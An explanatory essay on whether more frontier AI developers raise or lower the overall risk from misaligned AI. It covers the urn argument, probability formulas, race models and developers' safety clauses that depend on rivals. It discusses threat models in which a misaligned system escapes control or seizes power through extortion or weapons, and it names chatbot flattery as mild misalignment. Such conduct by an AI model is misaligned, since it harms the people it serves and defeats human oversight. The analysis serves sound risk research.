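# The number of frontier AI developers and the overall chance of misaligned AI

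## What is the disagreement about the number of AI developers?

A few companies, nearly all American or Chinese, train the most capable AI systems. Researchers who study the dangers of these systems disagree about whether the number of developers affects the risk, and in which direction. Some think fewer developers would be safer, because each additional company or state at the frontier might build a system that escapes human control. Others think several developers are safer than one, because more teams would try to build a safe system and everyone else would resist a system that went wrong. Governments have some power to change the number by merging existing projects, licensing new ones or closing all but the leader, and some AI policy proposals would have the United States do something like this.

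An AI system is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. A familiar, mild example is a chatbot that flatters people because flattery earned good ratings in training. The disagreement about the number of AI developers concerns misaligned systems capable enough to do grave harm.

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains its own AI models at or near the best current capability. This excludes the many firms that build products on models they rent. A draw is one instance of somebody building a powerful AI system that may turn out misaligned. A company makes another draw each time it trains a new model, but the debate mostly treats more developers as more draws. A misaligned outlier is a misaligned system in a world where most other powerful systems are aligned, meaning they pursue what their makers intended.

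The same is true of campfires in a dry forest. One careful group of campers will very probably keep its fire contained. With twenty equally careful groups, the chance that at least one fire escapes is much higher. Whether the forest then burns depends on whether the other campers notice in time and have water.

### The urn argument

In December 2024 the research organisation Forethought released *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, a note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. The note compares one project with several on racing, the concentration of power, and the security of the models against theft. Aaron Scher commented on the version posted to the discussion forum LessWrong that it had missed at least one important argument.

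Scher compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are aligned systems and others are misaligned. People disagree about the proportions, which can change, for instance as alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the intended aims) improves. More projects mean more draws, because more actors are drawing and they have no shared process for deciding to stop. Scher wrote that the right strategy is to weight the urn heavily towards aligned systems and to "pull out as few as you can".

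Drawing more often also yields more good balls, so nothing so far shows that more draws are bad on balance. The argument therefore depends on Scher's view that a misaligned AGI does more harm than an aligned one does good. Scher thinks attack is easier than defence when human survival and control are at stake, so an actor trying to destroy humanity would beat one with similar resources trying to protect it. Scher supports this with intuitions rather than measurements. Human bodies die easily, a weakness AI systems do not share. People care a great deal about their own lives and their families', so extortion would probably work on the few whose cooperation an attacker needed. Engineered pandemics and autonomous weapons look easier to use than to stop. Scher concedes that killing everyone with present technology would be hard, but thinks that taking power may require much less. On this view,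 an aligned system would add little safety even if it arrived three months before the misaligned one.

Elsewhere, Scher extends this argument, saying that superintelligent systems might produce a century's worth of technology in five years, including many lethal inventions, and that the aligned systems would have to find a defence against every one in time.

The urn analogy comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) describes invention as drawing balls from an urn of possible technologies. White balls are beneficial, grey ones have mixed effects, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom hypothesises that continued development will at some point produce capabilities that make such devastation extremely likely, unless the world becomes far better at preventing dangerous acts and at acting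 together.

Scher calls the argument an application of this hypothesis to AI, but the balls represent different things. In Bostrom's urn, each ball is a kind of technology, and once anyone draws it, its colour is the same for everyone. Scher's balls are individual AI systems, so two companies working with much the same technology can draw different colours. The number of companies matters only if each ball is an individual system.

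An earlier version of the worry involved far more developers. Asya Bergal, writing for the research group AI Impacts, described scenarios in which a very large number of people can build unsafe AGI before anyone can build safe AGI, or in which someone builds safe AGI first but it lacks the defensive advantage to protect against the unsafe systems that soon follow. Bergal was extrapolating from machine learning at the time, when large organisations made most of the progress and smaller teams soon reproduced impressive results with far fewer resources.

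Scher distinguishes the argument from concerns about racing. Competition may tempt developers to cut corners, which puts more misaligned balls in the urn, but more projects would mean more draws even if developers felt no competitive pressure. The argument also differs from the unilateralist's curse, in which actors disagree about whether an action is worthwhile and the most optimistic of them goes ahead. Repeated draws are dangerous even if developers agree about everything. Scher gives the example of a 5 per cent risk of misalignment, which the world should take as few times as necessary. Scher would prefer a tightly controlled process of inspecting each ball, using any aligned system for alignment research to improve the urn, and drawing again only with good reason for confidence.

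### One good apple

One of the post's authors replied that Scher had assumed one bad apple spoils the bunch, when it was also plausible that "one good apple saves the bunch". A single responsible developer could find an alignment method that keeps working as systems grow more capable, and share it. It could also produce convincing experimental evidence that standard training methods lead to power-seeking systems, or develop safety practices that rivals could adopt without losing their business. The author added that the odds look better with five projects, two of which have solved alignment, than with one project that has a two-in-five chance of having solved it.

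The comparison is useful for testing intuitions because the average success rate is the same in both worlds. With one project, there is a 60 per cent chance that the world contains a misaligned system and no aligned one. With five, the world certainly contains two projects that know how to align their systems, but it may well also contain three misaligned systems. Someone who trusts those two projects to hold off the three misaligned systems will prefer five projects, while someone who shares Scher's view of attack and defence will prefer one.

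Scher accepted that one good developer might prevent a catastrophe across the whole group, but thought it unlikely without central control. If each of the three achievements happened, Scher gave a shared alignment solution a 75 per cent chance of meaningfully changing the risk of catastrophe, the experimental evidence 30 per cent and the safety practices 20 per cent. Scher's estimate for the evidence was low because either a government would act on it and stop the other companies, which Scher counted as centralisation, or the main developers would heed it voluntarily, which would leave perhaps one to three years before many others reached the same capability.

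Some of this disagreement is about what "centralisation" means. Davidson and Hadshar use it to mean that only one project carries out pre-training, the initial and most expensive stage of making a model. They would still count several companies as separate projects if each needed a regulator's approval for a large training run. Scher considers a regulator with that much control to be a central decision process. The two sides could therefore support the same law and disagree only about whether to call it centralisation.

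Another reply in the thread argued that more projects also means more attempts at alignment, so it is not obvious that going from one project to two or three does net harm. It added that a misaligned system with no equals is more worrying than one or even several misaligned systems in a wider population that includes powerful aligned ones. When several systems have comparable strength, the aligned ones can help people to notice an attack, repair the weaknesses it exploits and fight back, whereas if one system is far stronger than the rest, the outcome depends on whether that system is aligned. Davidson and Hadshar describe a similar check among humans, in which rival projects employ people with the expertise to recognise malpractice in a competitor and have a motive to expose it.

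Neither side takes the extreme position. The writer who spoke of good apples expected one good project to outweigh a bad one at late-2024 capability levels and for a few years after, but thought this might reverse once superhuman systems can design world-ending weapons. A later comment in the same thread ranks two projects above both one and six. Davidson and Hadshar's best guess is that a single western project would probably be worse than several, mainly because they fear that so much power in one place could end in a coup or a permanent dictatorship. They call the overall question very unclear and put the chance of doom from misalignment below 10 per cent. A reader who thinks it much more likely could accept their whole argument about power and still want fewer developers.

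### What the two arguments assume

The extra-draws argument requires developers to have separate chances of failure. If every company trains its systems in the same way and the method has a hidden flaw, all of their systems share that flaw, and a tenth developer adds almost nothing to the danger from the first. Scher claims only that the draws are "somewhat independent", which is enough for each additional developer to add some risk. How much it adds depends partly on the degree of independence.

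It also requires weak containment, where containment means detecting and stopping a misaligned system before its harm becomes irreversible. If containment nearly always works, a misaligned system causes a serious but recoverable accident that everyone learns from, but if it usually fails, the world is only as safe as its least aligned system, however many others are aligned.

The case for mutual restraint has three requirements of its own, and it fails if any of them is not met. First, the other systems must be aligned. Second, somebody must be willing to use them against the misaligned system. A company may well decide that trouble on a competitor's servers is not its problem, or may not want to reveal what its own models can do. Third, the aligned systems must be able to help, which means finding the misaligned system in time and having a defence that works against whatever it is doing.

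If all developers share a flaw that makes their systems misaligned, both arguments are weaker. Each additional developer adds little risk, and there are no aligned systems to restrain the misaligned ones. The main disagreement is about how well aligned systems can contain misaligned ones. The better containment works, the less harm an additional misaligned system does and the more an additional aligned system helps.

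### How many frontier developers there are

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, lead the field in December 2026. A larger group of companies, much of it Chinese, is some months behind. Many companies in this group release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures the lag between open-weight and proprietary models by finding the day a publicly available proprietary model first reached an open-weight model's score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with a score of 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, which an earlier Anthropic model had reached 93 days before. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177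 days behind. The research institute Epoch AI, which uses its own index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

However, the leaders and followers overlap. Carl Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that when Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it outscored Meta's Muse Wonder, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Xiaomi on another Artificial Analysis index.

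Counts of frontier developers run from about three to about ten, depending on how far behind a company can be and still qualify. Some are even lower: *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Michael Parekh, 2026) describes the frontier as a race between two companies. The newsletter Interconnects AI counts four substantive providers of closed models and describes the open-weight field as far more crowded. Adding Meta, Amazon, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi to the three leaders gives eight, and a looser standard could add a couple more. Legislators avoid ranking companies by setting thresholds for the computation used to train a model. *Explaining frontier model* (Luis Rijo, 2026) notes that EU law flags models at 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), while California and New York set a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

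The urn argument depends on how many organisations can build a system capable of grave harm, and a ranking of public models is only a rough guide to that. If this capability lies well above today's best models, two or three companies will probably reach it first and the rest will follow within months. Raschka's 93 days is almost exactly the three-month head start that Scher thought would do an aligned system little good. The real lead may be longer, because companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. Open weights also make the number of capable organisations hard to reduce, since nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

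## How does the chance of a misaligned system rise with the number of developers?

Suppose every developer has the same chance, p, of building a misaligned system, and one developer's failure does not change the chance that another fails. Draws of this kind are independent. The chance of at least one failure is easiest to find by first working out the chance of none. One developer succeeds with probability 1 − p. Independent probabilities multiply, so two developers both succeed with probability (1 − p)², and n developers all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. In every other case somebody has built a misaligned system, and the chance of that is

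1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With five developers and p at 10 per cent, the chance that all five succeed is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, which leaves a 41 per cent chance of at least one misaligned system.

| Chance that each developer fails | 1 developer | 2 developers | 5 developers | 10 developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 2.0% | 4.9% | 9.6% |
| 5% | 5% | 9.8% | 22.6% | 40.1% |
| 10% | 10% | 19.0% | 41.0% | 65.1% |

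When p is 1 per cent, the risk with ten developers is almost ten times the risk with one. When p is 10 per cent, it is six and a half times as high, because in many of the bad cases two or more developers fail at once. The table also shows that halving the number of developers lowers the risk about as much as each developer taking enough care to halve p. With ten developers and a p of 10 per cent, the risk is 65 per cent. It falls to 41 per cent if there are five developers instead, and to 40 per cent if p is 5 per cent instead.

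Nobody knows the right value of p, and the nearest thing to evidence is opinion about the total risk. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares the answers of AI models with those of 1,321 AI researchers. The researchers' median estimate of existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) was 5 per cent. Their mean was 16.2 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of their answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent. If five independent developers accounted for all of a 5 per cent risk, and any failure was fatal, each would have about a 1 per cent chance of failing. If the total risk were 70 per cent, each would have about a 21 per cent chance. The table uses illustrative values from within that range.

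Suppose each new model counts as a separate draw with a 1 per cent chance of failure. Five developers that each train three generations of dangerous models then make 15 draws, and the chance of at least one failure is 14 per cent, compared with 5 per cent if each developer counts as a single draw. The higher figure probably overstates the risk, because successive models from one company share staff, code and data, so they are far from independent.

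### What one more developer adds

Subtracting the risk with n − 1 developers from the risk with n gives the amount the nth developer adds:

(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ − (1 − p)ⁿ = p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

The right-hand side is the chance that the newcomer fails (p) multiplied by the chance that every other developer succeeds. If another developer has already built a misaligned system, the newcomer's failure does not change whether one exists.

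When p is small, the other developers will probably all succeed, so a new developer adds nearly its full chance of failure to the total. A tenth developer with a 1 per cent chance of failing adds 0.9 percentage points. At 10 per cent it adds 3.9 points, well under half of its own risk. At 50 per cent it adds only 0.1 points, because at least one of the other nine has almost certainly produced a misaligned system already. The increase in percentage points is largest when p equals 1/n, which is 10 per cent for a tenth developer.

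The argument for fewer developers is therefore strongest for people who think each developer will probably succeed. At the 5 per cent risk per developer in Scher's example, going from five developers to one cuts the total risk from 23 per cent to 5. At 50 per cent, going from ten developers to five only lowers the total from 99.9 per cent to 96.9. Someone that pessimistic should want a far lower p, or no developers at all. Later mergers also reduce the risk more than earlier ones. At 10 per cent each, going from ten developers to nine removes 3.9 percentage points of risk, while going from two to one removes nine.

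### When developers differ

Real developers are not equally careful. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight models, finds significant disparities in safety practices across developers and jurisdictions. Uneven practices do not reveal how far the chances of failure differ, but they make equal chances unlikely. The formula is easy to adapt. If the developers' chances of failure are p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance of at least one misaligned system is

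1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If four careful developers each have a 1 per cent chance of producing a misaligned system, the chance that at least one does so is 3.9 per cent. Adding a fifth, careless developer with a 20 per cent chance raises the total to 23 per cent. If a government then closed three of the careful developers, the total would fall only to 21 per cent, whereas closing the careless one would return it to 3.9 per cent. It would take about 22 careful developers to create as much risk as the careless one.

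So it matters who joins as well as how many do, though the two are connected. If one entrant in ten is careless, a group of five has a 41 per cent chance of including at least one, and a group of ten has a 65 per cent chance, by the same formula as before. The real chance may be higher because of the unilateralist's curse, which Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Entrants select themselves, and an organisation that underestimates the danger of frontier AI has one less reason to stay out, so the field may well contain a disproportionate number of developers who are too relaxed about it.

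### From a misaligned system to a catastrophe

All these figures are chances that a misaligned system exists. Estimating the chance of a catastrophe also requires an aggregation rule, which is an assumption about how the alignment of each system determines what happens to the world. The choice of rule matters far more than anything in the tables so far. With five developers at 10 per cent each, the chance of catastrophe is 41 per cent if one misaligned system is enough to cause it, but one in 100,000 if all five systems must be misaligned.

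Under the most pessimistic rule, one misaligned system is enough to cause a catastrophe, so the chance of catastrophe equals the chance that at least one such system exists. This rule applies if a misaligned system can do irreversible harm whatever the other systems do. Engineers call an arrangement that fails when any one part fails a series system. TU Delft's *System Reliability* gives as examples a chain, which breaks if any link breaks, and a ring of dikes, which lets water in if any segment gives way.

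The economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, builds this rule into a model of competing companies, in which a catastrophe at any one of them destroys what all of them stood to gain. In Gan's illustrative scenario, three companies have a combined risk of 75 per cent. Gan takes this figure from the forecasting group AI Futures Project and does not present it as an estimate. If the three contribute equally, each has a 37 per cent chance of causing the catastrophe, and a fourth that behaved the same way would raise the total to 84 per cent. Gan also lets the companies change speed in response to one another. When the danger from each company at a given speed stays fixed, companies may slow down as rivals join, but total risk still rises with each added company, from one to five. Gan's main version instead divides a fixed total danger among the companies,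 so that adding one does not in itself add danger. This isolates the effect of competition, but it means that anyone citing the model on the number of developers needs to say which version they mean.

Another possibility is that the first developer to reach some critical level of capability gains a lasting advantage. If its system is aligned, it prevents later misaligned ones from doing harm, and if not, it takes control irreversibly. If each developer has the same 10 per cent chance of building a misaligned system, the chance of catastrophe is then also 10 per cent, whether there is one developer or a hundred, because only the first system's alignment affects the outcome.

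When developers differ in their chances of failure, the risk is the average of those chances, weighted by how likely each developer is to arrive first. Adding careful developers can then lower the risk. If the careless developer from the earlier example works alone, the risk is 20 per cent. If the four careful ones join and all five are equally likely to arrive first, it falls to 4.8 per cent, whereas it rose to 23 per cent under the rule that one failure is enough. The result depends heavily on who is fastest. If the careless developer has a 60 per cent chance of arriving first, perhaps because it spends less time on safety, the risk is 12.4 per cent.

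The outcome might also depend on the share of systems that are aligned. This assumption suits a world in which several systems of similar strength hold one another in check, and the risk then depends on what share is enough. If catastrophe follows only when more than half of the systems are misaligned, five developers that each have a 10 per cent chance of failure face a risk of 0.9 per cent. If two misaligned systems out of five can overpower the rest, the risk is 8 per cent. If the chance of catastrophe equals the share misaligned, it averages 10 per cent for any number of developers. When catastrophe requires a misaligned majority, extra developers reduce the risk only if each is more likely to succeed than to fail. If each has a 60 per cent chance of failure, the risk is 60 per cent with one developer and 68 per cent with five.

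Under the most hopeful rule, one aligned system is enough to prevent catastrophe. Every developer would then have to fail for catastrophe to occur, which has probability pⁿ. If five developers each have a 10 per cent chance of failing, the probability is 0.1⁵, or 0.001 per cent. TU Delft's equivalent is a parallel system, such as a second ring of dikes inside the first.

| Chance of catastrophe if each developer has a 10% chance of failure | 1 developer | 2 developers | 5 developers | 10 developers |
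|---|---|---|---|---|
| One failure is enough | 10% | 19% | 41% | 65% |
| The first system decides | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| More than half must be misaligned | 10% | 1% | 0.9% | 0.01% |
| One aligned system is enough | 10% | 1% | 0.001% | 0.00000001% |

The rules give the same result when there is one developer, and their results move further apart with each developer added. Scher's position is close to the first row. The reply that one good apple can save the bunch belongs near the bottom of the table, though its author did not claim that this would always happen.

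The tiny numbers at the bottom are the least reliable because they depend most on the assumption of independence. As TU Delft notes, positive dependence between components makes a series system less likely to fail and a parallel system more likely to. Even a 1 per cent chance of a single flaw that ruins all five systems would raise the chance that all five are misaligned from 0.001 per cent to about 1 per cent, a thousand times higher, while barely changing the 41 per cent chance that at least one is.

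### Weakest links and best shots

Economists faced a similar question when studying public goods, which are benefits such as clean air that everyone enjoys whether or not they helped provide them. The standard theory took the amount of a public good to be the sum of everyone's contributions. Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that for some goods only the smallest contribution counts (the weakest-link case), and for others only the largest (the best-shot case). In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1985) writes the weakest-link case as X = min xᵢ, where X is the amount available to the community and xᵢ is person i's contribution. The best-shot case replaces the minimum with the maximum.

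Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies these ideas to the chance that a computer system fails, and illustrates them with city walls. If an attacker can climb over the lowest point of a wall, the city's safety depends on the builder who made the least effort. If the city has several walls, one behind another, its safety depends only on the highest wall.

We can apply weakest-link and best-shot rules to AI by scoring each system 1 if it is aligned and 0 if it is misaligned. A weakest-link rule takes the minimum score, which is 1 only if every system is aligned, so one misaligned system is enough for failure. A best-shot rule takes the maximum score, which is 1 if at least one system is aligned.

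However, Varian applies the minimum to people's effort, while the urn argument applies it to results. In Varian's model, a larger group makes a weakest-link system less reliable because it is more likely to include someone who finds effort very burdensome. If everyone is identical, the size of the group makes no difference. In the at-least-one formula, the risk rises even among identical developers, because each one adds another chance for bad luck. More developers could therefore mean more risk for two separate reasons, first because there are more chances for bad luck, and second because the worst developer is likely to be worse. Certifying every developer to the same high standard would deal only with the second.

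Hirshleifer also describes cases between the two extremes, in which every contribution counts but the smallest count most. The rule that the outcome depends on the share aligned also falls between them. Cornes (2007), in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, treats the weakest link and the best shot as the ends of a range of "weaker-link" and "better-shot" goods. For AI, a case in between seems more plausible than either extreme, because a misaligned system would probably do more damage than an equally strong aligned one could prevent, but would not be certain to win.

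The effect of an extra developer may also depend on the kind of safety work involved. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) treats basic safety and monitoring as a weakest-link problem, because unsafe development in one place could endanger everyone. It treats fundamental technical advances, such as methods for proving that a system behaves as intended, as a best-shot problem, because one success can benefit every developer. An extra developer could therefore raise both the risk of an accident and the chance of a discovery that makes accidents rarer, though the discovery would help only if it came before the accident and other developers adopted it. Scher and the defenders of several projects were largely arguing about these two effects.

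The rule may affect behaviour too. The experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly confirmed the prediction that people leave the work to others least often when the smallest contribution determines the outcome (weakest link) and most often when the largest does (best shot). If that carries over to AI companies, believing that one aligned system will save everybody could make each company less careful, and p would not stay at 10 per cent.

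### Marginal risk

A developer could use these formulas to argue that, if others are building dangerous systems anyway, it should be judged by its marginal risk, the amount its own work adds to the total. The AI researcher David Scott Krueger criticized this reasoning in a 2026 blog post. He first made a rough calculation that with three to ten frontier developers, each one's marginal risk should be between a third and a tenth of the total. He argued that a reduction of that size is unlikely to make an unacceptable risk of human extinction acceptable.

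A commenter replied with a counterexample. In it, three developers each have an independent 80 per cent chance of building a superintelligent system able to kill everyone, but only a 10 per cent chance of having aligned it well enough by then. All three are about equally likely to build one first, and the outcome for the world depends on whether the first system is aligned.

The chance that none of the three reaches the deadly level is 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent, so the chance that at least one does is 99.2 per cent. Multiplying by the 90 per cent chance that the first system is misaligned gives an 89.28 per cent chance of doom. With two developers, the chance that at least one reaches the deadly level is 96 per cent, and the chance of doom is 86.4 per cent. The first developer therefore adds 72 percentage points to the chance of doom, the second adds 14.4, and the third adds only 2.88.

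The example assumes that the first system built determines the outcome. Another developer therefore adds risk only by making it more likely that someone builds one, and if that were already certain, a third developer would add no risk. With the same inputs and the rule that one failure is enough, the chance of doom would be 92.2 per cent for two developers and 97.8 per cent for three. Under the rule that one aligned system is enough, the chance would be 72 per cent for one developer, rise to 80.6 per cent for two and fall to 77.1 per cent for three. The second developer raises the risk even under this most hopeful rule, because it makes a potentially deadly system more likely to exist and will probably not align it. With the third, the added chance of an aligned system slightly outweighs that effect.

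Krueger accepted that the first calculation was too simple and added a note to the post. If two systems go rogue and either alone would have killed everyone, the second makes no difference, so the simple division is more accurate when risks are small. The developers also use similar technology, so their risks are not independent.

These corrections make each developer's marginal risk smaller, but they also show why marginal risk is a weak standard. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 50 per cent chance of failure, and one failure is enough. Each developer adds only a tenth of a percentage point to the total risk, yet that total is 99.9 per cent. The ten contributions add up to about one point. The other 99 come from cases in which several developers fail together, so removing any one of them would change nothing. A regulator that approved every project with a small marginal risk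 would therefore approve all ten.

Krueger's post makes the same complaint in moral terms. If a laboratory is so careless with dangerous viruses that it has a 1 per cent chance each month of starting a pandemic, the existence of a second, equally careless laboratory does not make its conduct acceptable. Krueger also says that a developer can keep the marginal risk of each step low by taking smaller steps at the same overall pace, and that ten companies each adding 1 per cent a month together add about 10 per cent.

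Another commenter objected that nobody uses this argument to justify building AGI, and that developers take part because they believe their presence improves the odds of a good future. A careful developer can indeed lower the total risk if the first system determines the outcome and the developer has a real chance of building it before careless rivals do. Krueger answered that the target was the concept's growing role in AI policy, not any particular person's reasons for working in the field.

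Krueger also considers marginal risk a barrier to cooperation, because developers who reason this way take everyone else's recklessness as fixed, when they could all agree not to build systems with unacceptable risks. In the exchange over the three-developer example, Krueger remarked that if the risk were as high as 80 per cent, even a project working alone would probably not want to go ahead. The situation would then resemble a stag hunt, in which everyone prefers to cooperate as long as they trust the others to do the same. This is an easier problem than the prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, but it is only easier if the developers themselves believe the risk is that high.

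## Does another developer make the others more or less careful?

The calculations so far assume that a new developer doesn't change the others' chances of failure. In practice, a newcomer may change how the others behave, and this can matter more than the risk it adds itself. Suppose four developers each have a 5 per cent chance of failure. The chance that at least one builds a misaligned system is 18.5 per cent, and adding a fifth developer with the same chance of failure raises it to 22.6 per cent. If competition from the fifth raises every developer's chance of failure to 8 per cent, the total is 34 per cent. If the fifth instead discovers a safety method that lowers every developer's chance to 3 per cent, the total is 14 per cent, which is below the original 18.5 per cent.

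### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how another developer could make the others less careful. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI system. Each team's capability, c, is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

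The value of μ sets how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. A team that drops every precaution gains one point. If μ is 4, differences in skill usually outweigh that point, but if μ is 0.1, the most reckless team nearly always wins.

A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

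In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one of them lowers its safety by a small amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cost is a higher chance of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which comes to ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost. That happens at s = μ/(en), so the risk of disaster is

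1 − μ/(en)

as long as μ is less than en. If μ is larger, every team chooses complete safety and the risk is zero.

With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the risk is 50 per cent. Five teams each choose one fifth, and the risk is 80 per cent. An extra rival makes each team less likely to win, and a team faces the danger created by its own safety cuts only if it wins. Each team therefore expects less harm from cutting safety, while a small cut still improves its chance of winning by the same amount.

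In the private-information case, each team knows its own capability and nobody else's. Weak teams then take the most risk. If K stands for en − e + 1, a team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/K, or 1 if x is larger than K. The risk of disaster is

1 − nμ/((n + 1)K) if μ is less than K, and Kⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) otherwise.

In the public-information case, everyone knows everyone's capability. The most capable team always wins, and the precautions it can afford depend on its lead over the second. If the lead is Δ, it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. More teams mean a smaller average lead, and the risk is

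1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) if μ is less than e. Otherwise the formula has an extra term, + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ).

| Risk of disaster | 2 teams | 5 teams | 10 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, e = 1, no information | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| μ = 1, e = 1, private information | 66.7% | 83.3% | 90.9% |
| μ = 1, e = 1, public information | 66.7% | 83.3% | 90.9% |
| μ = 4, e = 0.5, no information | 0% | 0% | 20% |
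| μ = 4, e = 0.5, private information | 4.7% | 4.0% | 33.9% |
| μ = 4, e = 0.5, public information | 12.0% | 26.5% | 44.0% |

With no information or public information, extra teams never lower the risk, but Armstrong and colleagues found that they can when information is private and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. However, each team also takes more risk at any given level of skill as rivals join, so the risk eventually rises again. At μ = 4 and e = 0.5, the formula gives a risk of 4.7 per cent with two teams, 3.1 per cent with three or four, 4.0 per cent with five, 6.4 per cent with six and 34 per cent with ten. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging groups to merge, and think that splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations.

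This result is separate from the extra-draws argument, because in the model the first system alone decides the outcome. Extra teams raise the risk only by making the winner less careful. If every system counted, they would also raise it by adding systems that could fail. If all five teams in the 80 per cent example finished their systems and one failure was enough, the risk would be 99.97 per cent by the at-least-one formula, though teams that expected this might choose differently.

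### How far the result depends on the model

The percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes that complete safety removes all risk, so a team with no rivals would never cause a disaster. Real developers might fail to align a system however careful they are, so the model exaggerates the benefit of having only one developer.

It also gives every team the same payoff of zero after a disaster, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. A company that expected to bear most of the damage from its own failure would have more reason to be careful. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which teams that ignore safety move faster but may suffer a setback that erases their own gains and no one else's. This model fits a failure that ruins one company's product better than it fits the loss of human control over AI, which would harm everyone.

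In Gan's model of competing companies, spending on safety is fixed, and companies choose how much of their computing power to use to make models more capable. Gan asks how large a reduction in danger would persuade a company to accept one more month of delay. In the main version, which divides a fixed total danger among the companies, the required reduction grows with the number of companies. When another company joins, each existing company is responsible for a smaller part of the danger, so slowing down alone achieves less, and each has one more rival to take business from.

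With Gan's illustrative numbers, companies put 11 per cent of their computing power into capability research when there are two of them, 50 per cent when there are three, and 95 per cent, the most the model allows, when there are four or five. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53 per cent with two companies to 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four or five, entirely because the companies rush more.

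In the version where each company adds its own fixed risk, commercial pressure is highest with three companies. Beyond three, a month's lead adds less to any one company's chance of winning the race, so the pressure eases and companies may slow down as rivals join, even though the total risk still rises.

The number of companies may not determine how careful they are. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that each choose their speed at every moment, where a disaster ends both companies' profits. At intermediate levels of danger, the model has one equilibrium in which both race and another in which both hold back. The same two companies could end up in either, depending on what each expects the other to do.

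### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Many frontier developers publish safety frameworks that set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and the protections they require. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), counted 13 organisations with such frameworks in October 2025. At least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred explicitly or implicitly to marginal risk relative to competitors, so the reasoning that Krueger criticised was already part of company policy.

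Some developers' safety policies allowed them to weaken their own safeguards in response to a rival's actions. Under its May 2025 policy, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent measures. It reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small, and it promised to press the US government for regulation if this happened. OpenAI introduced a similar clause in April 2025 and lists its conditions in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. It would first confirm that a rival had released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would also announce any change publicly, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

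The other four were less direct. In September 2025, Google DeepMind allowed for lower security around a model if public models with weaker security were at least as capable. Microsoft and Amazon compared the help a model could give an attacker with the help already available. Meta counted a model as critical only if a catastrophe would not happen without that model. Read literally, Meta's test means that if two companies released equally dangerous models, neither would count as critical, though Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the test.

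These clauses make some sense when the danger is misuse, because a terrorist who can already use one unprotected model may gain little from a second. They make much less sense for misaligned systems, because each one may escape control by itself. Williams and colleagues add that escaped systems might exchange code and strategies. They also doubt that a company can accurately judge its rivals' safeguards, since rivals keep many of them secret.

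The number of developers matters because a single careless one can trigger the clause. If each rival has a 10 per cent chance of releasing a dangerous model with weak safeguards, a company with one rival has a 10 per cent chance of being free to relax its own, and a company with nine has a 61 per cent chance. Williams and colleagues warn that one such release could lead many companies to lower their standards at once. They also describe a slower decline in which each company accepts a small increase in risk and nobody notices the total. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* raises the same concern about judging each new model against the most dangerous ones already available.

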